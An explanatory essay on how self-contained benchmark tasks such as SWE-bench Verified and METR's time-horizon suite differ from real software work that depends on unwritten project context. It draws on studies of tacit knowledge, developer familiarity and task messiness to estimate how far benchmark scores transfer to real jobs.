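# Self-contained benchmark tasks and context-heavy real work

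## What a benchmark task includes and a job leaves out

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Many current benchmarks test agents, which are AI models that run in a loop with tools, so they can read files, run commands, look at what happened and act again. Most agent benchmarks use software tasks, partly because one program can check whether another works.

By November 2026 the strongest public models could finish benchmark tasks that take a skilled person about a working week. That month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that six models had tried real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and that none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

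One possible cause of that gap is that benchmark tasks are self-contained. The builder supplies the instructions, the files and the test of success, and a competent outsider can finish the task from those materials alone. People at work also rely on a good deal that nobody has gathered for them. Following a single bug through both settings is the easiest way to see what that includes.

### From a bug report to a hidden test

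SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bug fixes and small changes from twelve popular Python software projects. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) examine it in detail.

A software project keeps its code and the history of every change in a repository. In a public project, anyone can file an issue, a written report of a bug or a request for a change. Somebody then writes a fix and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change that others review. The maintainers, who look after the repository, decide whether to merge the pull request (accept it into the code).

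One of the 500 items began as an issue in sympy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. The issue described a simple fault and suggested a possible fix. The merged pull request differed slightly from the suggestion and changed five lines of code.

The benchmark's builders later scraped merged pull requests and the issues behind them, keeping only pull requests that also changed the project's tests (small pieces of code that run part of the program and check the result). Three human annotators then checked whether each candidate had a clear issue and appropriate tests, and whether it could be solved from the information given. They rejected over two thirds of the candidates but kept the sympy bug, which was rated as under 15 minutes' work.

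An agent that attempts the item gets the title and text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the merge. It can't see the human fix or the tests. After the agent explores the code and edits some files, a grading program applies the agent's edits and runs two sets of tests. The "fail-to-pass" tests failed while the bug was there and should now pass. The "pass-to-pass" tests passed before and should still pass, which guards against a repair that breaks something else. The item counts as solved if every test passes. Grading by code in this way, with no human judgment, is called algorithmic scoring.

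### The same bug on a maintainer's desk

Brand and Denain remark that models receive "what a repository maintainer would see", but a maintainer also knows things that aren't on the screen. Suppose a sympy maintainer opens the same issue (the details are invented). She has already met two bugs from the same function this year, so she goes straight to it. The suggested fix would work, but it uses a construction the project avoids, and last month she sent back a newcomer's pull request for using it. A colleague is halfway through replacing the whole module, so a thorough repair might last only three weeks. With a release due on Friday, she writes a small patch and leaves the colleague a note.

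An excellent programmer from outside would know none of this, and the issue doesn't mention it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, call such knowledge "context". An appendix footnote defines it as information that experienced employees use to complete a task, but that the task description does not state and most external experts do not have. The paper's example is also a maintainer with a bug. The maintainer guesses at the cause from past bugs in the same package, uses familiarity with the code to find the fault, and chooses between a quick patch and a more thorough fix based on the organisation's priorities.

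This definition of context is narrower than the everyday one. It excludes anything written in the issue and any skill that experts elsewhere also have, however rare. In the last step of the example, the quick patch and the thorough fix might both pass the same tests, so a grading program could not detect whether the maintainer chose well.

A benchmark task settles four matters in advance that the maintainer has to settle for herself, or settled years ago.

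The most obvious context a job requires is knowledge of the codebase. SWE-bench Verified includes the entire repository, but its tasks are small repairs that require little of this knowledge. Annotators judged that an experienced engineer familiar with the code could finish about 90% of the 500 items within an hour, and that only three would take more than four hours. Models have also very likely trained on the code, since all of it is public. Django, a framework for building websites, supplies nearly half of the items, and five projects supply over 80%. An agent may therefore know Django almost as well as an insider, but it would lack that familiarity with a company's private code.

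The standard of success is also fixed before the agent starts, even though the agent cannot see it. The annotators were supposed to make sure that a reader could infer it from the issue, but they missed some cases. Brand and Denain examined by hand 40 of the 85 items that none of five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 to be invalid. In one, the merged fix did not use the type of warning proposed in the issue. In another, the issue is about negative hours, but the tests also check negative minutes. These tasks are underspecified, meaning that the instructions leave open choices that affect whether the result is acceptable. Brand and Denain estimate that 5% to 10% of the items in the whole benchmark are flawed. The figure falls towards 5% if the judge relies more on expert knowledge of each project's conventions, because some items that are unclear to an outsider are clear to someone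 who knows the project.

A benchmark task also includes earlier decisions, which are easier to overlook. Every item in the benchmark exists because a maintainer agreed that something was wrong and worth fixing, then merged a fix, so an agent never has to ask whether the behaviour is a bug. A maintainer reading a new issue has to ask that first, and may close it without touching the code.

The maintainer can also ask the person who reported the bug for details, and she will hear about it if her patch causes serious problems for a colleague. The agent on SWE-bench Verified can't ask anyone for details, and it has no colleagues who would be affected by its patch.

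Some of the missing context is discoverable, meaning that the instructions omit it but a search of the available files, records or tools would find it. House style is visible in the surrounding code, and old decisions often survive in the repository's history, sometimes with reasons attached. But an agreement made over lunch and a plan that only the project's lead knows about are not recorded. A better agent or a longer search may fix a failure caused by missing discoverable context, but somebody has to tell the agent about context that no search would find. How much an agent can discover also depends on its access, since one that can read the team's chat can find more than one that sees only the code.

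Kwa and colleagues suggest that an AI system able to carry out month-long tasks might pick up context the way a new employee does, and then do high-context work as well, because new employees begin to complete onboarding after roughly a month. That seems reasonable for discoverable context. But new employees also learn a lot by asking questions and making mistakes in front of colleagues, and an agent can learn that way only where someone has arranged for it. The article that Kwa and colleagues cite also gives a range of a few weeks to more than a year for onboarding.

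### Why builders leave the context out

METR's tasks consist of instructions (usually a sentence or two, at most a few paragraphs), some starting materials such as code, data and documentation, and a scoring function. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR publishes its measurements, explains that the tasks are self-contained and well-specified so that they are fair to both agents and humans. The humans are baseliners, skilled outsiders whom METR pays to do a task so that it can measure how long the task takes a person. If a task required two years' familiarity with a codebase, a baseliner would fail for lack of that experience, and the comparison would be a poor measure of skill.

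Cost is another reason to use self-contained tasks. The 2025 paper drew on more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours. METR now runs each task six times per model, roughly a thousand runs in all, and having people review that much work for every new release would cost more than scoring it with a script. Self-contained tasks are also repeatable, because next year's model can start from exactly the same files. Work that involves asking a colleague is harder to repeat, since someone who has already answered a question can't approach it afresh.

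Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that mechanical grading tilts benchmarks towards clearly defined tasks. Brand and Denain describe an example in SWE-bench Verified, where annotators removed issues with an unclear scope that someone with more context might have solved. This filtering improves the test, but it also removes the tasks where inside knowledge matters most.

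SWE-bench Verified is old, but the benchmarks that developers now quote share part of its problem. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) examines nine benchmarks from the published evaluations of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. One benchmark had too little documentation to analyse. Of the other eight, seven report a pass rate, the share of tasks on which the agent's work met the acceptance criteria, and most report little else. For six of the eight, Berndt and colleagues had to infer from the tasks what ability the builders meant to test. They argue that a pass rate on finished code is weak evidence of whether an agent can work out requirements, design a system, review other people's code or maintain a program over time, but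 they do not conclude that any of the benchmarks is invalid.

Some newer benchmarks include part of the missing material. Maintainers of 36 open-source repositories wrote FrontierCode's 150 tasks and set the grading criteria, which include whether a change follows the project's conventions and stays within scope. An agent that fails any criterion marked as blocking scores zero. The grade therefore reflects the maintainers' taste, but the agent still works alone on a problem that someone else has chosen and described.

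METR has been candid about its own suite. Kwa and colleagues list five ways in which its tasks differ from real ones:

- A piece of code scores every task. This constrains the form of the answer and leaves less room for open-ended work or value judgments.
- No task involves other autonomous agents, whether as partners or as competitors.
- Few tasks require the agent to make efficient use of a limited resource.
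- Few tasks punish a single mistake, partly because punishing tasks would make human baselines more expensive.
- The surroundings mostly stay as they are unless the agent changes them.

Kwa and colleagues mention missing context separately from these five properties, at the start of the same appendix. The distinction is useful because a task can have most of the five properties and require no inside knowledge, such as bidding against strangers at a live auction on a tight budget. Renaming a variable to suit a team's unwritten convention has none of the five, but a stranger will still get it wrong. The paper includes the five properties in a broader "messiness score", which counts up to 16 such features per task.

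### The time horizon

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, expresses an agent's benchmark results as human working time. It is how long people take to do the tasks that the agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. It does not measure how long the agent runs, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they finish.

For each task METR takes the times of the baseliners who succeeded and computes their geometric mean, an average that suits quantities which vary by multiples (the geometric mean of 30 and 120 minutes is 60). It then fits this curve to each agent's record of successes and failures:

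p = σ((log h − log t) × β)

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is how long the task takes a human, h is the agent's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero and σ(0) is 0.5, so h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

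An agent with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6, with logarithms to base 2, has about a 23% chance of completing a task that takes people 240 minutes. The task is two doublings above the horizon, so log h − log t is −2. Multiplying by 0.6 gives −1.2, and σ(−1.2) is about 0.23. On a 15-minute task, two doublings below the horizon, the agent has a 77% chance. Its chance reaches 80% when the task takes people about 12 minutes, a fifth of that horizon. This matches METR's finding that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

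The probability is an average over tasks, and the success rate on an individual task can be much closer to 0% or 100%. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and succeeded only some of the time on the rest.

The t in the formula is the time a task takes someone unfamiliar with its context. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours, and says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean eight hours of an experienced professional's normal work.

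### How far the measurements reach

When Kwa and colleagues wrote, the best model they tested, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Within a year, the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most tasks behind the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less. In March, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The interval is wide because an agent that solves nearly every task in the suite has few failures to show where its limit lies. Intervals this wide make it hard to rank two strong models. By May, METR's page carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

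METR addressed the shortage of long tasks with a new suite, released on 20 November when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). The suite adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is about a working week, and time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information. The models did worse on work that called for judgment. For example, when METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

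So the old suite can no longer measure the best models, but the new one can measure them roughly. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human timings included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between baseliners would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 40-hour horizon anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

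Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different weakness in the formula, which assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for the agent by the same amount. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily elsewhere. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

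Benchmarks may also have a limit that adding more tasks will not remove. One contributor to the forum thread *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that most work that takes a person 16 hours or more is not fully self-contained. This seems right, because a stranger can be given everything needed to fix a bug but usually not everything needed to do two weeks of someone's job. A builder who wants two-week tasks has to either find the unusual ones that are self-contained or write down a great deal of information that the people doing the job never had to write down.

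### An agent alone and a person with an agent

All of these scores measure an agent working by itself. Most people who use AI at work instead give it a piece of the job, look at the result, and correct it or start again. The usual measure for this way of working is the change in completion time, which is the time a job takes with AI allowed divided by the time it takes without, minus one. If a two-hour job takes 2.4 hours with AI, the change is +20%, a slowdown; if it takes 1.5 hours, the change is −25%, a speedup.

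Neither measure predicts the other very well. An agent that would choose the wrong fix on its own might save the sympy maintainer an hour if she told it, in two sentences, about the Friday release and the colleague's rewrite. A patch that passes every test could also take her an hour to read and repair.

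## What knowing the project is worth to a human expert

A skilled programmer who took over from the sympy maintainer would work more slowly than she does, at least for a while. How much more slowly, and whether good documentation would close the gap, are old questions about people. The answers also affect what it means to say that an agent can do a two-hour task, since the same task may take an outsider two hours and an insider ten minutes.

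### Knowledge that stays with the programmers

The philosopher Michael Polanyi made "tacit knowledge" the usual term for knowledge that its owner can't fully put into words. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). People can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how. A physicist can write down the rule by which cyclists keep their balance, but nobody learns to ride by reading it.

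The computer scientist Peter Naur makes a related argument about software in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), drawing on a different philosopher, Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's sense, a person has a theory of an activity if they can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Naur thought that programmers mainly produce a theory of this kind, about how their program handles some part of the world, and that the code and its documentation are secondary.

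His best evidence is a story about two teams. Group A had written a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run), and it worked very well. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language on a different computer. Group B got the full annotated code, much written design discussion, and a contract under which group A would give personal advice. When group B sent over its plans, group A saw at once that several major parts ignored facilities already built into the compiler and relied on patches that would have ruined its structure. Group A proposed simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

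Group A's documents discussed the neglected facilities at length, so group B had the information. Group B was also highly motivated, but didn't see that the information applied. Giving an agent access to the right file might not be enough either.

Naur thought that a programmer knows three things that go beyond the documents: what each piece of code corresponds to in the world, why it was written that way, and how a new demand resembles something the program already does. He compared recognising that resemblance to recognising a face or a tune, and thought no list of criteria could replace it. He concluded that a program dies when the team with this knowledge breaks up, even if the program goes on running. He called reviving it from documentation alone "strictly impossible" and thought a new team would usually do better to solve the problem afresh.

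I̶t is hard to get a conclusion that strong from a couple of cases.

 

Naur immediately qualifies this claim, remarking that a completely dead program is rare because a new team nearly always includes somebody with a little of the old knowledge. The comparison with faces is also dated, because computers now learn to recognise faces from examples, although nobody has written down the criteria. An agent might likewise learn from examples what no manual could teach it, but it would need enough examples from the same project, and it may have few for a company's private code.

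### Unwritten, or scattered through the records

A more ordinary objection to Naur is that much of this knowledge just hasn't been written down, like the sympy maintainer's Friday release, or can be found only in pieces, with half of a decision in a bug report and the reason for it in somebody's email.

Aranda and Venolia (2009), in *The Secret Life of Bugs*, provide some evidence on how far such a search would get. They reconstructed the histories of ten recently closed bugs at Microsoft, each in four stages. They first ran an automated analysis of the bug's database record, then added an automated analysis of emails and other repositories. Next they read all this evidence closely and drew inferences from it. Finally they interviewed the participants, 26 people in all.

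The ten finished histories contain 617 events in total. The bug records alone yielded 103, or 17%. Automated analysis of the other records raised the share to 51%, and human reading raised it to 84%. In four cases the interviews added no events. This is fairly encouraging for someone who has only the records to search, especially since current agents can attempt the kind of reading that needed a person in 2008.

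But often only interviews could recover the reasons for decisions. Aranda and Venolia found "why" questions the hardest to answer from the records, such as why a group sorting through new bugs decided not to fix one of them. In every case but one, even the full set of electronic traces omitted important details. Some records were also wrong, which leaves a searcher who trusts them worse off than one who finds nothing and asks someone. One bug was labeled "Won't Fix" when the program was behaving as designed, and 10% of the people who answered a follow-up survey said the recorded resolution of their latest bug was inaccurate.

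I would not lean on the 84% too hard, since three long histories account for about four fifths of the events.

 

Reconstructing everything that happened to a bug also takes more information than fixing it. Aranda and Venolia think gaps in the records may be less of a problem in open-source projects, where people communicate mostly in writing, but they leave the question to further studies.

### A limit on guessing

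Simple arithmetic shows what happens when the missing information is out of reach. Suppose that an acceptable result depends on n independent choices, that each choice has k equally plausible options, and that only one option in each case is acceptable. The agent can't look up the answers or ask anyone. Whatever it picks, it has a 1/k chance of being right on each choice, so its chance of success on the whole task is at most

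(1/k)^n

With three two-way choices, the limit is (1/2)^3, or 12.5%. In the maintainer's version, the choices might be whether to write a quick patch or a thorough one, whether to keep an old behaviour that some users rely on, and whether to put the fix in this release or the next. Better programming skills would not raise the limit, because nothing the agent can see shows which options are right. A human expert who knew no more about the project would face the same limit.

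Searching and asking raise it quickly. Each two-way choice that the agent settles doubles its best possible chance, from 12.5% to 25%, then 50%, then 100%. If a search has probability q of settling any one choice correctly, and the agent guesses when the search finds nothing, the limit becomes

(q + (1 − q)/k)^n

For three two-way choices and q = 0.8, this is 0.9^3, or about 73%. The calculation assumes that the search never returns a wrong answer, which is probably optimistic, judging by the Microsoft records.

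Assuming the options are equally plausible is also pessimistic, because an experienced outsider can often guess what a project would prefer. If the usual practice elsewhere is right 80% of the time, following it on all three choices succeeds about 51% of the time. The choices also tend to be related. The Friday release might determine all three, so the agent would be making one guess with a 50% chance of being right. A reviewer may also accept several answers or send the work back with a comment.

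So the formula is most useful for drawing attention to the number of choices that remain after the agent has searched and asked. A self-contained task is designed to have none. A longer job probably has more, and if a week's work contained five independent two-way choices that nobody would explain, the limit would be about 3%. Few workplaces would leave a new colleague in that position for a week, but a person can easily do this to an agent by giving it a one-line prompt and then being unavailable to answer questions.

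### Surgeons and new developers

These arguments don't establish how much familiarity with a project helps an expert in practice. One way to find out is to compare the same expert's work on a familiar project and an unfamiliar one.

Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, studied heart surgeons who operate at more than one hospital to find out how much of a freelancer's performance carries over between workplaces. A surgeon's results at a given hospital improved significantly with more operations there, but not with more operations at other hospitals. If practice built only general skill, the operations at other hospitals should have helped too.

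Huckman and Pisano suggest that surgeons become familiar with the assets of a particular hospital, but they describe their evidence for this explanation as preliminary (quoted in Healthcare Economist, 2009). The pattern could have other causes, such as surgeons taking more of their patients to the hospital where their operations already go well. Huckman and Pisano also conclude only that some portion of performance is specific to the hospital, so a large portion may not be. And what a surgeon learns at a hospital may include how to work with a particular team in an operating theatre, which is very different from a programmer's knowledge of why a function has an odd name.

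In *Developer Fluency*, Zhou and Mockus (2010) tracked how software developers' output changed with time on a project. The number of tasks a developer finished per month levelled off within a few months in three small and medium-sized projects, but took up to a year to do so in a large one. But newcomers tend to get easier tasks, and when Zhou and Mockus adjusted for difficulty, productivity kept rising throughout the three years they measured. Developers also moved steadily towards tasks that mattered more to the project as a whole.

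Some of that growth must be general skill, since people get better at programming while they learn a project, and the developers who stay for three years may differ from those who leave. Even so, the result suggests that newcomers still know less than their colleagues after a month of onboarding. In the smaller projects, a count of finished tasks would have made it look as if they caught up in roughly a month, because it misses the change in what people were working on.

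### Five issues from METR's own repository

Kwa and colleagues timed insiders and outsiders on the same work, and ran agents on it too. They used five real, recent issues from an internal METR repository, none of which had leaked into the models' training data. One issue contained two separate pieces of work, so they split it, which made six task variants. SWE-bench Verified requires that a program be able to check the answers, but Kwa and colleagues did not.

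The repository's maintainers had fixed the issues as part of their jobs, and METR recorded how long they took. Outside baseliners attempted some of the same issues, as did three 2024 models: GPT-4o, the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o1. Maintainers then reviewed the solutions as if they were pull requests. A solution scored 0 if it was wrong and needed fundamental rework, 0.25 if it needed minor changes before merging, 0.75 if it had small blemishes but could be merged, and 1 if it could be merged as is.

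| Issue | Maintainer's time | Baseliner's time (score) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min (1.0) | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min (0.25) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9-1 | 235 min | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9-2 | 5 min | 69 min (1.0), on a slight variant | 0 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 20 min | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min (0.75) | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

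The model scores are averages, over five runs in most cases and up to twelve for Issue 11.

On the four variants with times for both maintainers and baseliners, the maintainers were about 5 to 18 times faster. The smallest ratio, from Issue 8, understates the maintainers' advantage, because the baseliner spent 113 minutes on a solution that the maintainers would not have merged. Apart from its title, that issue was one sentence long: the hierarchical bootstrapping did not reweight runs. (Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty by resampling the data.) That is enough for somebody who wrote the analysis, but an outsider has to find out which weights the author means and where they belong.

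Baseliners spent some of their extra time on general technical knowledge rather than project context. Some had to ask what DVC (a tool for managing data and analysis pipelines) was or remind themselves how bootstrapping works, both of which plenty of experts outside METR know. The models had this knowledge too, but according to Kwa and colleagues, they had difficulty with the larger context of a real codebase. A baseliner and a model can therefore both fail where a maintainer succeeds, but for different reasons, so a baseliner's time is an imperfect measure of what the agent lacks.

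Familiarity also helped with judging the work. When two maintainers scored the same solutions, their scores correlated at 88% to 91%, compared with 50% to 60% for contractors. Maintainers were also faster, averaging 3.5 minutes per solution to the contractors' 8. For an issue that a maintainer can fix in five minutes, even a short review uses up much of the time an agent could save, although easier issues were generally quicker to review.

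### Whose clock fits the agents

Issue 11 asked for simple comments in ten Python files. It was the simplest issue for the maintainers, who took less than five minutes, but a baseliner needed 93 minutes. The models made 31 attempts and never produced a solution that could be merged. GPT-4o averaged 0.02 over twelve runs, which is what one score of 0.25 and eleven zeros would give.

The time-horizon formula shows how surprising this is. o1, which had a horizon of about 39 minutes at the time, scored 0 in all eight runs. I use base-2 logarithms and the same illustrative slope as before, β = 0.6. The maintainer's five minutes is 2.96 doublings below the horizon, which gives a predicted success rate of σ(0.6 × 2.96), or about 86%. The baseliner's 93 minutes is 1.25 doublings above it, which gives σ(−0.6 × 1.25), or about 32%.

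The eight runs should count as one observation, because an agent that fails a task once often fails it every time. The chance of a failure is 14% going by the maintainer's time and 68% going by the baseliner's. A failure therefore favours the baseliner's time by a factor of nearly five, which is modest evidence.

Taken alone, two other issues would suggest the opposite, that o1 worked like someone who already knew the project. Maintainers took 5 minutes each on Issue 1 and Issue 9-2, which again predicts 86%, while the baseliners' times predict only 35% and 38%. o1's average scores were 0.875 and 0.85.

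Averaging over the four variants with both human times is more informative. The next table uses the same slope for all three models, with horizons of about 9 minutes for GPT-4o, 29 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) and 39 for o1.

| Model | Success predicted from maintainers' times | Success predicted from baseliners' times | Actual average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 13% | 0.09 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 76% | 28% | 0.36 |
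| o1 | 80% | 33% | 0.43 |

A review score with partial credit only approximates a success rate, and the slope is a round number rather than a fitted one. But the baseliners' times come closer for every model. This agrees with Kwa and colleagues' cautious inference that a time horizon may correspond better to the labour of someone with little context than to an insider's. If so, a maintainer would finish some of the tasks at the edge of a one-hour horizon in five minutes.

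Six variants from one repository are weak evidence, and the comparison of the two sets of times rests on only four. The three models also attempted the same four tasks, so their results are not independent confirmation. The baseliners' times do fit o1's results, since it mostly solved the two issues that took them 69 and 81 minutes and never solved the two that took 93 and 113. But a random ordering of four issues would put the two it mostly solved ahead of the other two one time in six.

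The models are also two years old. A current agent might handle ten files of comments without trouble, and the experiment can't show whether its failures would still correlate with how long the tasks took outsiders. The human timings are less outdated, since someone new to a codebase in 2026 still has to learn how it works, though probably with an AI model's help.

### Fixes labelled "under 15 minutes"

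A second timing check in the same paper gives a similar result for short tasks. For the difficulty labels in SWE-bench Verified, annotators estimated how long each task would take an engineer with a few hours' familiarity with the codebase. Kwa and colleagues paid baseliners to do six of the tasks. The four labeled "under 15 minutes" took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, and the two labeled "1 to 4 hours" each took between two and three hours.

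The labels were about right for the longer tasks and too low for three of the four short ones. Kwa and colleagues had converted "under 15 minutes" to 3.9 minutes for the time-horizon formula. The geometric mean of the actual times for the four short tasks was 32.9 minutes, more than eight times as long.

An error confined to short tasks can distort a trend, because weak models succeed mostly on short tasks. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's own tasks but only 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, where the labels made the tasks it solved look trivial. The horizons for o1 were 39 minutes on METR's tasks and 51 on SWE-bench Verified. An artificially low starting point makes progress look faster. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks, and Kwa and colleagues think the labels explain part of the difference.

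The extra time that baseliners need on an unfamiliar project looks more like a fixed amount than a multiple of the maintainer's time. On METR's internal issues, baseliners took about 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainer, but the differences in minutes were much more alike, at 76, 93, 64 and 88. That suggests they need an hour or so to set up the code, learn the tools and find the right file. Baseliners on METR's ordinary tasks need less time to get started, but on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes they still spend between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A fixed amount of extra time would also explain why the longer SWE-bench tasks took roughly as long as their labels predicted.

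These readings lead to very different estimates for a current agent with a horizon of about 40 hours. If insiders are 5 to 18 times faster at everything, the agent's horizon is only about two to eight hours of an insider's work. If outsiders just lose an hour or two at the start, it is still nearly 40 hours.

Not knowing the project seems to add a fixed amount of time to small, well-described repairs. That seems much less likely for a week of ordinary project work, because the developers Zhou and Mockus followed were still improving after three years, and group B went wrong on design decisions rather than on setting up its tools. Timing insiders and outsiders on the same long job would help settle the question, but METR's experiment has no baseliner time for its only long issue, which took a maintainer nearly four hours.

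## Task messiness as a predictor of agent failure

Six task variants from one repository can't show which features of a job make agents fail. Kwa and colleagues used METR's main suite, which has far more tasks, to test whether agents do worse on messy tasks than the tasks' length would predict. Messiness is their term for how closely a task resembles the untidy parts of real work, and it is distinct from a need for context.

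The idea that messiness predicts failure came partly from reading transcripts. Agents did badly when they couldn't easily tell whether a solution was right. Two of the hardest tasks for their length involved guessing a hidden function that had to be probed sparingly. Agents also rarely looked for information until they were stuck. In one task, the instructions pointed to a file documenting an interface, but agents typically guessed how it worked and opened the file only after an error. Half of a sample of 32 failed o1 runs ended because the agent gave up or submitted too early, often before it had looked at all the relevant code.

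### Sixteen yes-or-no questions

Kwa and colleagues scored two parts of their suite for messiness: HCAST, a set of 97 software tasks that take people from a minute to 30 hours, and RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks of eight hours each. They left out the 66 tasks that take a person less than a minute. Two contractors and one researcher answered 16 yes-or-no questions about the tasks. The questions fall roughly into four groups, and a task's messiness score is its number of yes answers.

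| Group | A task gets one point for each of these |
|---|---|
| Costly mistakes | It uses up a limited resource; the agent can't easily get back to the starting state; a fairly weak human would be somewhat likely to make a permanent mistake early on |
| Active surroundings | The environment changes by itself; it is hard to tell which effects the agent caused; an opponent exploits weak play; the work needs real-time coordination |
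| Unclear success | Code alone does not settle the score; the instructions leave out part of the scoring in a way that affects what to do; the result must also serve an unstated purpose; the agent has no ready-made way to check its answer |
| Demands of the work | It comes from or represents a real problem that nobody has simplified; the agent must gather information it could not know beforehand; an unusual constraint causes much of the difficulty; the agent must modify itself or its tools; the agent must permanently improve its own general performance |

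Some of the definitions are quite precise. Labellers marked a task as allowing a permanent mistake if they judged that a person at the 20th percentile of those with the right background had more than a 20% chance of irreversibly lowering the possible score in the first half of the work. For the unstated purpose, the paper gives the example of training a good small model. A model that takes a minute to produce each word fragment might meet every written target and still be useless. The task gets the point for an unstated purpose only if the scoring checks for that kind of failure.

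Every yes counts the same, so two tasks that each score 3 may be messy in entirely different ways. The tasks in the suite are also fairly tidy, with a mean score of 3.2 and none above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, depending on the details.

### From labels to a slope

Messier tasks also tend to be longer, and agents do worse on longer tasks anyway. Kwa and colleagues therefore used the time-horizon formula to predict each agent's success rate from task length alone. They ran each agent about eight times per task and subtracted the predicted rate from the observed one, calling the difference the excess success rate.

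The agent with a 60-minute horizon from the earlier example has a predicted success rate of 23% on a four-hour task. If it succeeds in one run out of eight, its observed rate is 12.5% and its excess success rate is about −10 percentage points. If messy tasks are harder than tidy tasks of the same length, they should have lower excess success rates.

Among HCAST tasks of similar length, agents tend to succeed less often on the messier ones. A straight line fitted to the excess success rates has a slope of −0.081, so each extra point of messiness goes with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower. The R² is 0.251, so messiness, even measured by a crude count, accounts for about a quarter of the variation that remains after adjusting for length.

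Much of the remaining variation is systematic, because different models tend to fail on the same tasks. Their raw success rates correlate at 0.71 on average. The correlation is still 0.38 after adjusting for task length, so the models must share some difficulties, presumably including messiness, that the human timings don't capture.

With the illustrative slope used earlier (β = 0.6), the formula predicts the same fall, from 50% to 41.9%, when a task becomes about 1.5 times as long. So near the middle of the curve, one point of messiness lowers an agent's success rate about as much as half a doubling in task length.

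The average task in the suite has a messiness score of 3.2, and the messiest has a score of 8. If each point of messiness lowers the success rate by 8.1 percentage points, the 4.8-point difference lowers it by about 39 percentage points. An agent that succeeds on 60% of averagely messy tasks of a given length would succeed on about 21% of the messiest tasks of that length.

The same line gives absurd results for a research paper. Compared with a task of average messiness, it predicts a success rate 47 percentage points lower at a score of 9 and about 96 points lower at 15. An agent with a 90% success rate at average messiness would therefore have a rate of −6% at 15. Kwa and colleagues use the straight line only as a rough measure of the effect's size. They have no data above a score of 8, so success might level off at a few percent, or one particular feature might bring it to zero well before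 15.

### A lower level or a slower trend

The second finding matters more for forecasts. Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a messier and a tidier group and tracked agents' success on each. On tasks under an hour, success rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate, with no sign of a plateau.

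If agents have a shorter time horizon on messy tasks but improve at the same rate, the forecast is delayed by a fixed amount. If they improve more slowly on messy tasks, the delay keeps growing. The paper illustrates this with o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. A month of work is 167 hours, about eight doublings away, which would take 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. If o1's true horizon were half as long, reaching a month would take one more doubling, or 0.6 years. If each doubling took twice as long, it would take another 4.8 years.

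A gap in level matters even less when progress is faster. METR's November 2026 measurements put the doubling time at 3.6 months. At that rate, a horizon ten times shorter on messy work is 3.3 doublings, or about a year, behind. So someone who accepts the trend but thinks benchmarks exaggerate agents' abilities tenfold disagrees with METR's forecast by only about a year.

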